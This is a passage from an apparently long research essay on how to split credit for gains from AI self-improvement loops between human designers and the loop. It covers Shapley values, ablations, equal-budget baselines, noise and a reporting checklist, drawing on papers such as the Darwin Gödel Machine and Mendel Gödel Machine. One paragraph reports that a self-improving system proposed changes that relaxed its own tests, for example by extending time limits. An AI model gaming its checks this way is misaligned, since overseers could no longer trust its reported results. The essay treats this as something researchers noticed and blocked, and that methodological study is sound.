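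Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models to compare transformers, the design behind almost all current language models, with LSTMs, the older design they replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Combining their results with other estimates and extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they put the total gain from algorithms at 3,360-fold. At a budget about a million times smaller, the gain could be only 20-fold.

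This is a very large interaction. On a logarithmic scale, the Shapley value credits algorithms with the average of the two gains, or about 260-fold. That is far too high for a small laboratory and far too low for a company at the frontier, so both would learn more from the two original figures.

The starting point also matters. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, a modern technique that activates only part of the network at a time. Compared with an LSTM, their algorithmic advantage grows by 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it stays at about twofold. Any share of credit calculated from these growth rates would depend on which older model was the starting point.

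Gundlach and colleagues also had to divide an interaction. The improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM when combined, but multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. They therefore shrank the contributions of the smaller improvements in proportion to the logarithms of their separate gains. This convention is also reasonable, but it can produce different shares from Shapley values.

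Other researchers disagree about the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates under which the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates from models from 2023 to 2025 that the compute needed to match an earlier level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. That estimate includes improvements made after initial training, which Ho and colleagues left out.

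Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some algorithmic advances help little, or even hurt, when compute is scarce, and that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test them. Compute therefore also helped produce the algorithms, a contribution that a split based on finished models leaves out.

None of these studies separates the contributions of people from those of self-improvement loops, because human researchers designed most of the algorithms and set all of the budgets. Erdil and Besiroglu even excluded models that involved neural architecture search, the automated method most like a loop, because they judged that such models probably scale differently.

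### The modules of an agent

The benchmark CapaBench applies Shapley values to experiments instead of a fitted model. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting on failures. They test all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of these modules on tasks such as online shopping, mathematics and controlling a robot.

The researchers swap the model that runs a module instead of removing the module, because an agent without an action module can't do anything. Each module starts with a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then replace Llama with the tested model in one, several or all four modules. The value v(S) is the agent's success rate when the tested model runs the modules in S and Llama runs the others.

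This avoids combinations that can't run, but a module's Shapley value then measures how much the tested model improves on Llama in that role, not how important the role is. If the tested model planned as well as Llama, planning would get no credit, even if the agent failed every task without a plan.

Yang and colleagues report that modules with high Shapley values reliably improve performance when combined, so the values are useful for deciding which modules should get an expensive model. The same design would suit a self-improvement loop, with a plain prompt replacing the expert hints and the original improver replacing the evolving one.

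### Splitting one input into two

Someone has to decide what counts as one input before calculating any shares. In the invented example, the inputs are the hints and the loop. The system scored 20 with neither, 25 with the loop alone, 30 with the hints alone and 50 with both, so the Shapley values are 17.5 points for the hints and 12.5 for the loop.

Now suppose the hints fill two pages, each useless without the other, and we count the pages separately. The system and its scores are the same as before.

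| Contributor | Hints as one input | Hints as two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | 12.5 (42%) | 10 (33%) |
| Hints, first page | | 10 (33%) |
| Hints, second page | | 10 (33%) |
| Hints in total | 17.5 (58%) | 20 (67%) |

The loop loses 2.5 points because the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. The 15-point interaction between hints and loop now has three inputs instead of two, so the loop gets 5 of those points instead of 7.5.

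The effect is largest when every input is necessary. If the loop counts as one input, it gets half the gain alongside one designer input and an eighth alongside seven. Listing five necessary inputs to the Traveller victory, three from Lenat and two from EURISKO, would give Lenat's 60%. Anyone who wants the designers to look important can list their work as many separate inputs and the loop as one.

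A variant called the Owen value prevents this. It first divides the gain between groups, such as designers and loop, and then divides each group's share among its members. In the example, the loop's share stays at 12.5 points no matter how many pages the hints fill. Someone still has to choose the groups. The people who trained the base model could count as designers or as a separate group, and as a separate group they would get part of the credit for any gain that needs the model.

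Large inputs also hide which of their parts made the difference. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects from measurable factors. Knowing that crop varieties differ in yield is only a start towards finding the genetic and environmental factors responsible. The 66% that goes to the Hyperagents archive likewise covers both choosing good parents and keeping old agents available, and the calculation can't separate their contributions.

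### Costs, impossible runs and noise

A full calculation with n inputs needs 2ⁿ combinations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers supplied seven inputs by the count at the start, and self-change makes eight, which gives 256 combinations. One of its ablated runs costs about $10,000. At that price, testing every combination once would cost about $2.6 million, and testing each five times would cost about $12.8 million.

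Researchers can reduce the number of runs by sampling random orders in which to add the inputs one by one. Twenty inputs have over a million combinations, but 20 random orders need fewer than 400 runs. The shares are then estimates, with sampling error on top of the usual variation between runs.

Many combinations also can't run, such as any without a base model. We can count these as zero. If we add the base model to the robot calculation this way, the amount to divide rises from 0.312 to 0.372, because it now includes the starting agent's 0.060. The base model gets 0.199, the archive 0.111 and self-change 0.062.

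The credit for self-change has fallen by more than 40% without any new experiment. The base model's 53% share comes entirely from values set to zero without measurement.

Noise can make the shares unreliable even with two inputs. Across the five robot runs of each version, scores ranged from 0.180 to 0.348 with the archive alone and from 0 to 0.348 with self-change alone. If we keep the other two scores fixed and combine the extremes of these ranges, the share for self-change ranges from −6% to 77%. Such extreme combinations are unlikely, but the 34% estimate still has a wide margin of error.

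The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot result allows a rougher but more typical estimate. If all four scores vary independently, with the same standard deviation as the complete system's (2.3 points), the Shapley value of self-change has a standard error of

½ × √(4 × 2.3²) = 2.3 points

Its 5.0 points could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 9.5, or 2% to 40% of the 24-point gain. Averaging over the orders reduces the error a little, since the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 3.3 points.

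### When the designers go first

The Shapley value treats all orders as equally likely, but designers normally finish their work before a loop begins. Some variants average only over the orders that could happen. If the archive always comes before self-change, only one order remains. The table shows how several rules divide the same robot scores.

| Rule | Self-change | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Archive always first | 0.159 (51%) | 0.153 (49%) |
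| Shapley value | 0.1075 (34%) | 0.2045 (66%) |
| Interaction divided in proportion to what each adds alone | 0.084 (27%) | 0.228 (73%) |
| Self-change always first | 0.056 (18%) | 0.256 (82%) |

Putting the designers first reduces their credit, because the last contributor to arrive receives the whole interaction. On paper review, self-change would get the entire 0.710 and the archive nothing. As a general account of who deserves credit, this rule leads to absurd results, because somebody has to start the program after everything else is ready, and that person would get credit for the whole gain.

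Designers don't always go first, either. Lenat prepared EURISKO before it ran, then edited its results every morning. If each night's run and each morning's edit counted as a separate contributor, three weeks of work would have 42 contributors and over four trillion combinations to score. Crediting each step, in chronological order, with the change in score it brought would require only the score of the best fleet after each step. But when Lenat removed a mistake that would have wasted the next night's computing, the score would have risen during the night, and EURISKO would have received the credit.

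## Which methods published papers use

Neither *Hyperagents* nor the Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports Shapley values, but both report enough scores to calculate them. The table compares the main tests of credit.

| Method and case | Held fixed | Varied | What the result supports | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder's estimate: EURISKO | Nothing | Nothing | 60% to Lenat and 40% to the program, in Lenat's judgement | What the program could do without the morning edits |
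| Builder's estimate: Claude at Anthropic | The rating scale | The month | Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026 | The effect of that work on the next model |
| Removing an input: KataGo | Self-play and the other techniques | One technique at a time | Without Go-specific features, training needs 1.55 times the compute | The loop's own share |
| Freezing the improver: Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench | Starting agent, archive, number of turns | Whether the improver changes | 11 of the 30 points depend on a changing improver | The value of the rest of the loop |
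| Random sampling: nine mathematical problems | Models, prompts, evaluators, $20 per problem | How the search uses earlier programs | No clear benefit from ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery | People's work on the evaluators and formulations |
| Classical optimizer: autoresearch | Training script, 24 GPU-hours | Free code edits or 14 settings | TPE matches the best agent's gain | People's choice of settings and ranges |
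| Repeated sampling: Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 | Problems and checker | Training and number of attempts | Two attempts by the base model recover 90% of GRPO's gain | Which part of the training produced the gain |
| Placebo: random rewards for the same model | Training procedure | Whether the rewards are correct | Correct rewards add 7.7 points to a placebo gain of 21.4 | How much of the 21.4 correct rewards produce by another route |
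| Counting bits: 13 parameters | Original model | Size of the update | Training stored at most 208 bits | How hard those bits were to find |
| Shapley values: Hyperagents on robot rewards | Base model and tasks | Self-change and the archive | 34% to self-change and 66% to the archive | The score with neither, which nobody measured |

A method can't measure the value of anything it holds fixed, and in most of these cases that includes nearly everything people supplied. KataGo's ablations are the main exception.

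### Six loops from 2026

Most researchers who build a loop want to show that it works, and dividing the credit is at most a side question. Six papers from 2026 illustrate which tests they choose:

- Ren and colleagues present ELITE, their method for improving a coding agent without benchmark scores.
- *Mendel Gödel Machine* describes coding agents that rewrite themselves after comparing several earlier attempts at tasks.
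- Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, let an agent rewrite both its skill files and the procedure that improves them.
- Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ImproveAnyTask*, have an agent retrain a small language model for a given task.
- Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, use a language model to judge new versions of a coding agent before spending money on benchmark tests. Their system is called SIFT.
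- Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, improve the tools, skills and reference material of an agent that does legal work.

This is a small convenience sample, weighted towards papers with instructive experiments, so it can't establish how common a method is.

In the tally, "human inputs" are things many loops need from people, such as starting material, working procedures or checks on new versions. "Modules" are the parts of the paper's new method. The distinction is not sharp, because people write the modules too.

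| | Removes human inputs | Removes its own modules | Freezes the improver | Random or best-of-n sampling with an equal budget | Repeats whole runs | Counts bits | Computes Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Some | No | No |
| *Mendel Gödel Machine* | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
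| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fu and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Some | No | No |
| Geng and Liu | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 2, and 2 partly | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1, and 2 for some | 0 | 0 |

Module ablations are common in published papers, while bit counts and Shapley values are very rare. The number of papers that remove human inputs depends on how the term is defined. If it covers only knowledge about the task itself, no paper fully removes it. Wang and colleagues scored their agent with and without a hand-written skill, but every search started with the skill. Geng and Liu started a loop without any legal material, but only on ten tasks and without a matching run that began with the material.

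The zeros don't mean that nobody uses the other methods. TTT-Discover's researchers, for example, compared their training with independent sampling.

### Losses that exceed the gain

*Mendel Gödel Machine* builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and adds two ways of learning from past attempts. "Reaction-norm mutation" compares one agent's attempts at different tasks, and "cross-lineage hybridization" compares two agents' attempts at the same task. On Polyglot, with 200 evaluations per version, removing reaction-norm mutation lowered the final score by 13.5 points and removing hybridization lowered it by 18.6. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither, reached 77.9% with the same budget. It is close to the missing version with both removed, though it picks tasks slightly differently.

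| | Without hybridization | With hybridization |
|---|---|---|
| Without reaction-norm mutation | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| With reaction-norm mutation | 74.6% | 93.2% |

Together the additions raise the score by 15.3 points, less than half the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. By itself, hybridization adds 1.8 points and reaction-norm mutation subtracts 3.3. These differences amount to one or two tasks and could easily be luck, but there is no sign that either addition helps without the other. The Shapley values are 10.2 points for hybridization and 5.1 for reaction-norm mutation. The older system had already achieved 27.1 points of the total 42.4-point gain, and the ablations don't divide the credit for those points.

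In their ablations, Yao and colleagues replaced modules with basic versions, because deleting a whole stage would break the loop. In their system, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 chooses and carries out further training for a 4-billion-parameter model. The scaffold makes the agent pick one weakness, compare published remedies, and test the training on a small scale before the full run. One replacement was an unstructured summary of the model's errors. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks, with two complete runs per version. The plain agent is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same model and budget but without the scaffold.

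| | Average score | Points below the complete system |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 48.2% | 12.2 |
| Basic error analysis | 52.7% | 7.7 |
| Basic choice of remedy | 54.9% | 5.5 |
| Basic checks before training | 50.7% | 9.7 |
| Plain agent | 51.6% | 8.8 |
| Complete system | 60.4% | |

The three module losses add up to 22.9 points, almost twice the total gain and 2.6 times what the whole scaffold adds to a plain agent. The version with basic checks did slightly worse than the plain agent. A scaffold that pushes an agent towards ambitious training plans may do harm if nothing catches the mistakes in them.

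Deletion can further distort estimates of credit. Wang and colleagues tested their system on OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents. The complete system scored 55.3%. Freezing the procedure for improving skills lowered the score to 48.9%. Disabling one of four parts of that procedure lowered it to between 35.6% and 39.1%, close to the 36.1% that the hand-written skill scored before any search. An incomplete procedure was much worse than a complete one that never changed. The deletions mostly measure the damage to a procedure whose parts rely on each other, so they are a poor measure of the credit each part deserves.

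### Baselines with the same budget

The comparison with a plain agent is the most useful test of human input in the six papers because it removes the whole scaffold at once. Averaged over Yao and colleagues' 11 benchmarks, the plain agent raised an instruction-tuned model's scores by 3.9 points, and the agent with the scaffold raised them by 12.0. For a model without instruction tuning, the gains were 6.9 and 18.3 points. In both cases, about two-thirds of the gain with the scaffold depended on procedures that people wrote.

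This doesn't mean the designers deserve two-thirds of the credit, since the procedures achieve nothing without an agent to follow them. The designers also gave the plain agent an evaluator, tools and access to stronger models that could write training examples.

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's rewrite of existing human work with the original on an equal budget. The benchmark has ten research projects, each with its own algorithm for producing a model. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to rewrite the algorithm. For the eight projects that involve training, the new code then trains a model from scratch for up to twelve hours, and the original algorithm gets the same time on the same hardware. An evaluator that the agent cannot see scores both results.

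The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0. More than 40% of the attempts scored below 0.1, so the agents often made the algorithm worse. The experiment covers a single step rather than a loop, but the same design would suit a loop that rewrites its training code.

Both versions of the code run for twelve hours, but the agent can spend its four hours adapting its version to a run of that length on this GPU, while nobody retunes the original. Part of any gain could therefore come from adjusting settings, which a classical optimizer might do as well. Chi and colleagues partly address this by classifying what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 altered things like settings or the length of training without changing how the model learns. They averaged 0.126, while the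 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226. Agents that put in more reasoning effort were also more likely to make that kind of change, so the changes themselves don't explain the whole difference.

### One run or several

A lucky early change in a loop can affect every later step, and testing the final agent on more tasks doesn't show how lucky the run was. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a full run as the unit of replication. With the DeepSeek model, they ran ELITE and two competing systems three times each. With a Qwen model, they ran ELITE three times and each competitor once, and they also ran six of their seven ablations only once.

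Two of those single runs directly test the value of benchmark scores. Both versions wrote seven changes in each round and kept one. In one version, a language model chose the change by reading the code, and the final agent solved 83.3% of 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The other version chose the change by test scores, and its final agent solved 91.7%, five more tasks. This is a cleaner test of scoring than the comparison between ELITE and the Darwin Gödel Machine, but each version was run only once. The version that used scores also did two points better on SWE-bench Verified, but two points worse on Polyglot.

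The result of a single run can be fragile. Wang and colleagues report a 6.4-point advantage over a frozen improver on OfficeQA, from a search with five iterations. In another experiment, the complete system had six iterations and one more update to its improvement procedure, but it scored 48.9%, the same as the frozen version. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the advantage was 1.9 points, equivalent to one more success in 52.

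Choosing the best of many versions adds error to the measured improvement. Fu and colleagues searched for better agents on 50 command-line tasks, of which the starting agent solved 14. The highest scorer solved 19, apparently a gain of 10 percentage points. They then tested the selected agents three times on all 89 tasks in the benchmark. The highest scorer averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The agent that the judge had ranked first solved 18 tasks during the search and averaged 36.7% on the full benchmark. Someone who relied on the search scores would have discarded this agent and credited the loop with a gain that disappeared on the full benchmark.

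Geng and Liu report that scores on ten difficult legal tasks rose steadily from 45.3% to 55.8%. They plot the best score so far, which can never fall, but the scores of individual versions swung by several points from one step to the next. Some of the 10.5-point gain may therefore be luck.

### Costs, incentives and unnoticed inputs

The most obvious reason for the pattern in the tally is compute, because each ablation of a loop is another complete search. The four Polyglot runs for *Mendel Gödel Machine* took 167 hours on eight H100 GPUs, so five runs of each version would take about five weeks. The paper gives compute as the reason for its small number of runs. A bit count needs even more runs.

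But cost is only part of the explanation. An ELITE search with the DeepSeek model took about five hours and cost $8. At that rate, two more runs of each single-run ablation would have cost about $100, plus the cost of testing the final agents. Calculating the Shapley values for the two additions to the Mendel Gödel Machine requires no new runs.

Incentives probably matter too. Researchers need to show a contribution, and an ablation that lowers the score suggests that their new module is necessary, whereas a tie with random sampling makes it look superfluous. Consistent with this, *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports ablations of its two additions but not of the parts it took from the older system, and Yao and colleagues replaced only procedures that they had introduced. Researchers do publish unflattering results, however. Ren and colleagues argue that a loop can do without test scores, yet they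 report that choosing by scores did better on the benchmark they used for development.

Some human inputs are also easy to miss. The user of Yao and colleagues' system types a single sentence asking it to optimise the model for a benchmark. The process then looks almost free of human guidance, but the scaffold prescribes every stage. Fu and colleagues noticed that their system sometimes proposed changes that relaxed the test, for instance by extending time limits, so they restricted which files it could edit and rejected such changes. A report on the loop would normally count these steps as a safety measure, but they are also designer input, because the search could otherwise have raised its score without producing a better agent.

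Inputs that accumulate over a project are even harder to separate. Geng and Liu test GPT-5.5 with and without their complete scaffold on a benchmark of 1,251 legal matters, and the scaffold raises its score from 79.8% to 89.9%. The scaffold contains more than 2,300 reference entries and 1,251 skills, the same number as there are matters in the benchmark. The comparison doesn't show how much of this material the loop produced and how much people wrote, so we can't use it to divide the ten-point gain between them.

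### A minimal reporting list

Most of these problems have inexpensive remedies. A paper that claims a gain from self-improvement should:

- List what people supplied, including any models that judge or teach, the checks on new versions and the files the loop may not edit. When Ren and colleagues removed their automatic checks, the average over three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%.
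- Give the starting system a working answer format and a reasonable prompt before measuring the gain. A low starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B more than doubled the apparent effect of training in one study.
- Test the same model with the same budget but without the new scaffold. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, this baseline achieved about a third of the gain.
- Include independent sampling, or a classical optimizer if the loop mostly changes settings, and state which resource was equal. Gideoni and colleagues' simple baselines and the Centaur team's test of TPE both matched more elaborate searches.
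- Freeze the improver, if it can change, and leave everything else alone. Wang and colleagues' frozen version also produced only one candidate per iteration and could not share ideas between branches, so its lower score may not be due to the freezing.
- Report all four combinations of the two most important inputs. Without the score of the older Huxley-Gödel Machine, readers of *Mendel Gödel Machine* could not tell that its two additions seem to work only together.
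- Repeat whole runs of the baselines and ablations as well as the complete system, and publish every score. Fu and colleagues repeated one search three more times and got between 32.0% and 35.6% on Polyglot. Their version without the judge scored 29.8% in one run, so the judge's benefit could be anywhere from about 2 to 6 points even if that one run was typical.
- Test the selected version again on tasks that played no part in the search. On the command-line tasks, this step turned an apparent 10-point gain into a small loss.

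Bit counts and Shapley values are not on the list because readers can calculate them from the success rates and the four scores, which isn't possible for the results of a baseline that nobody ran.
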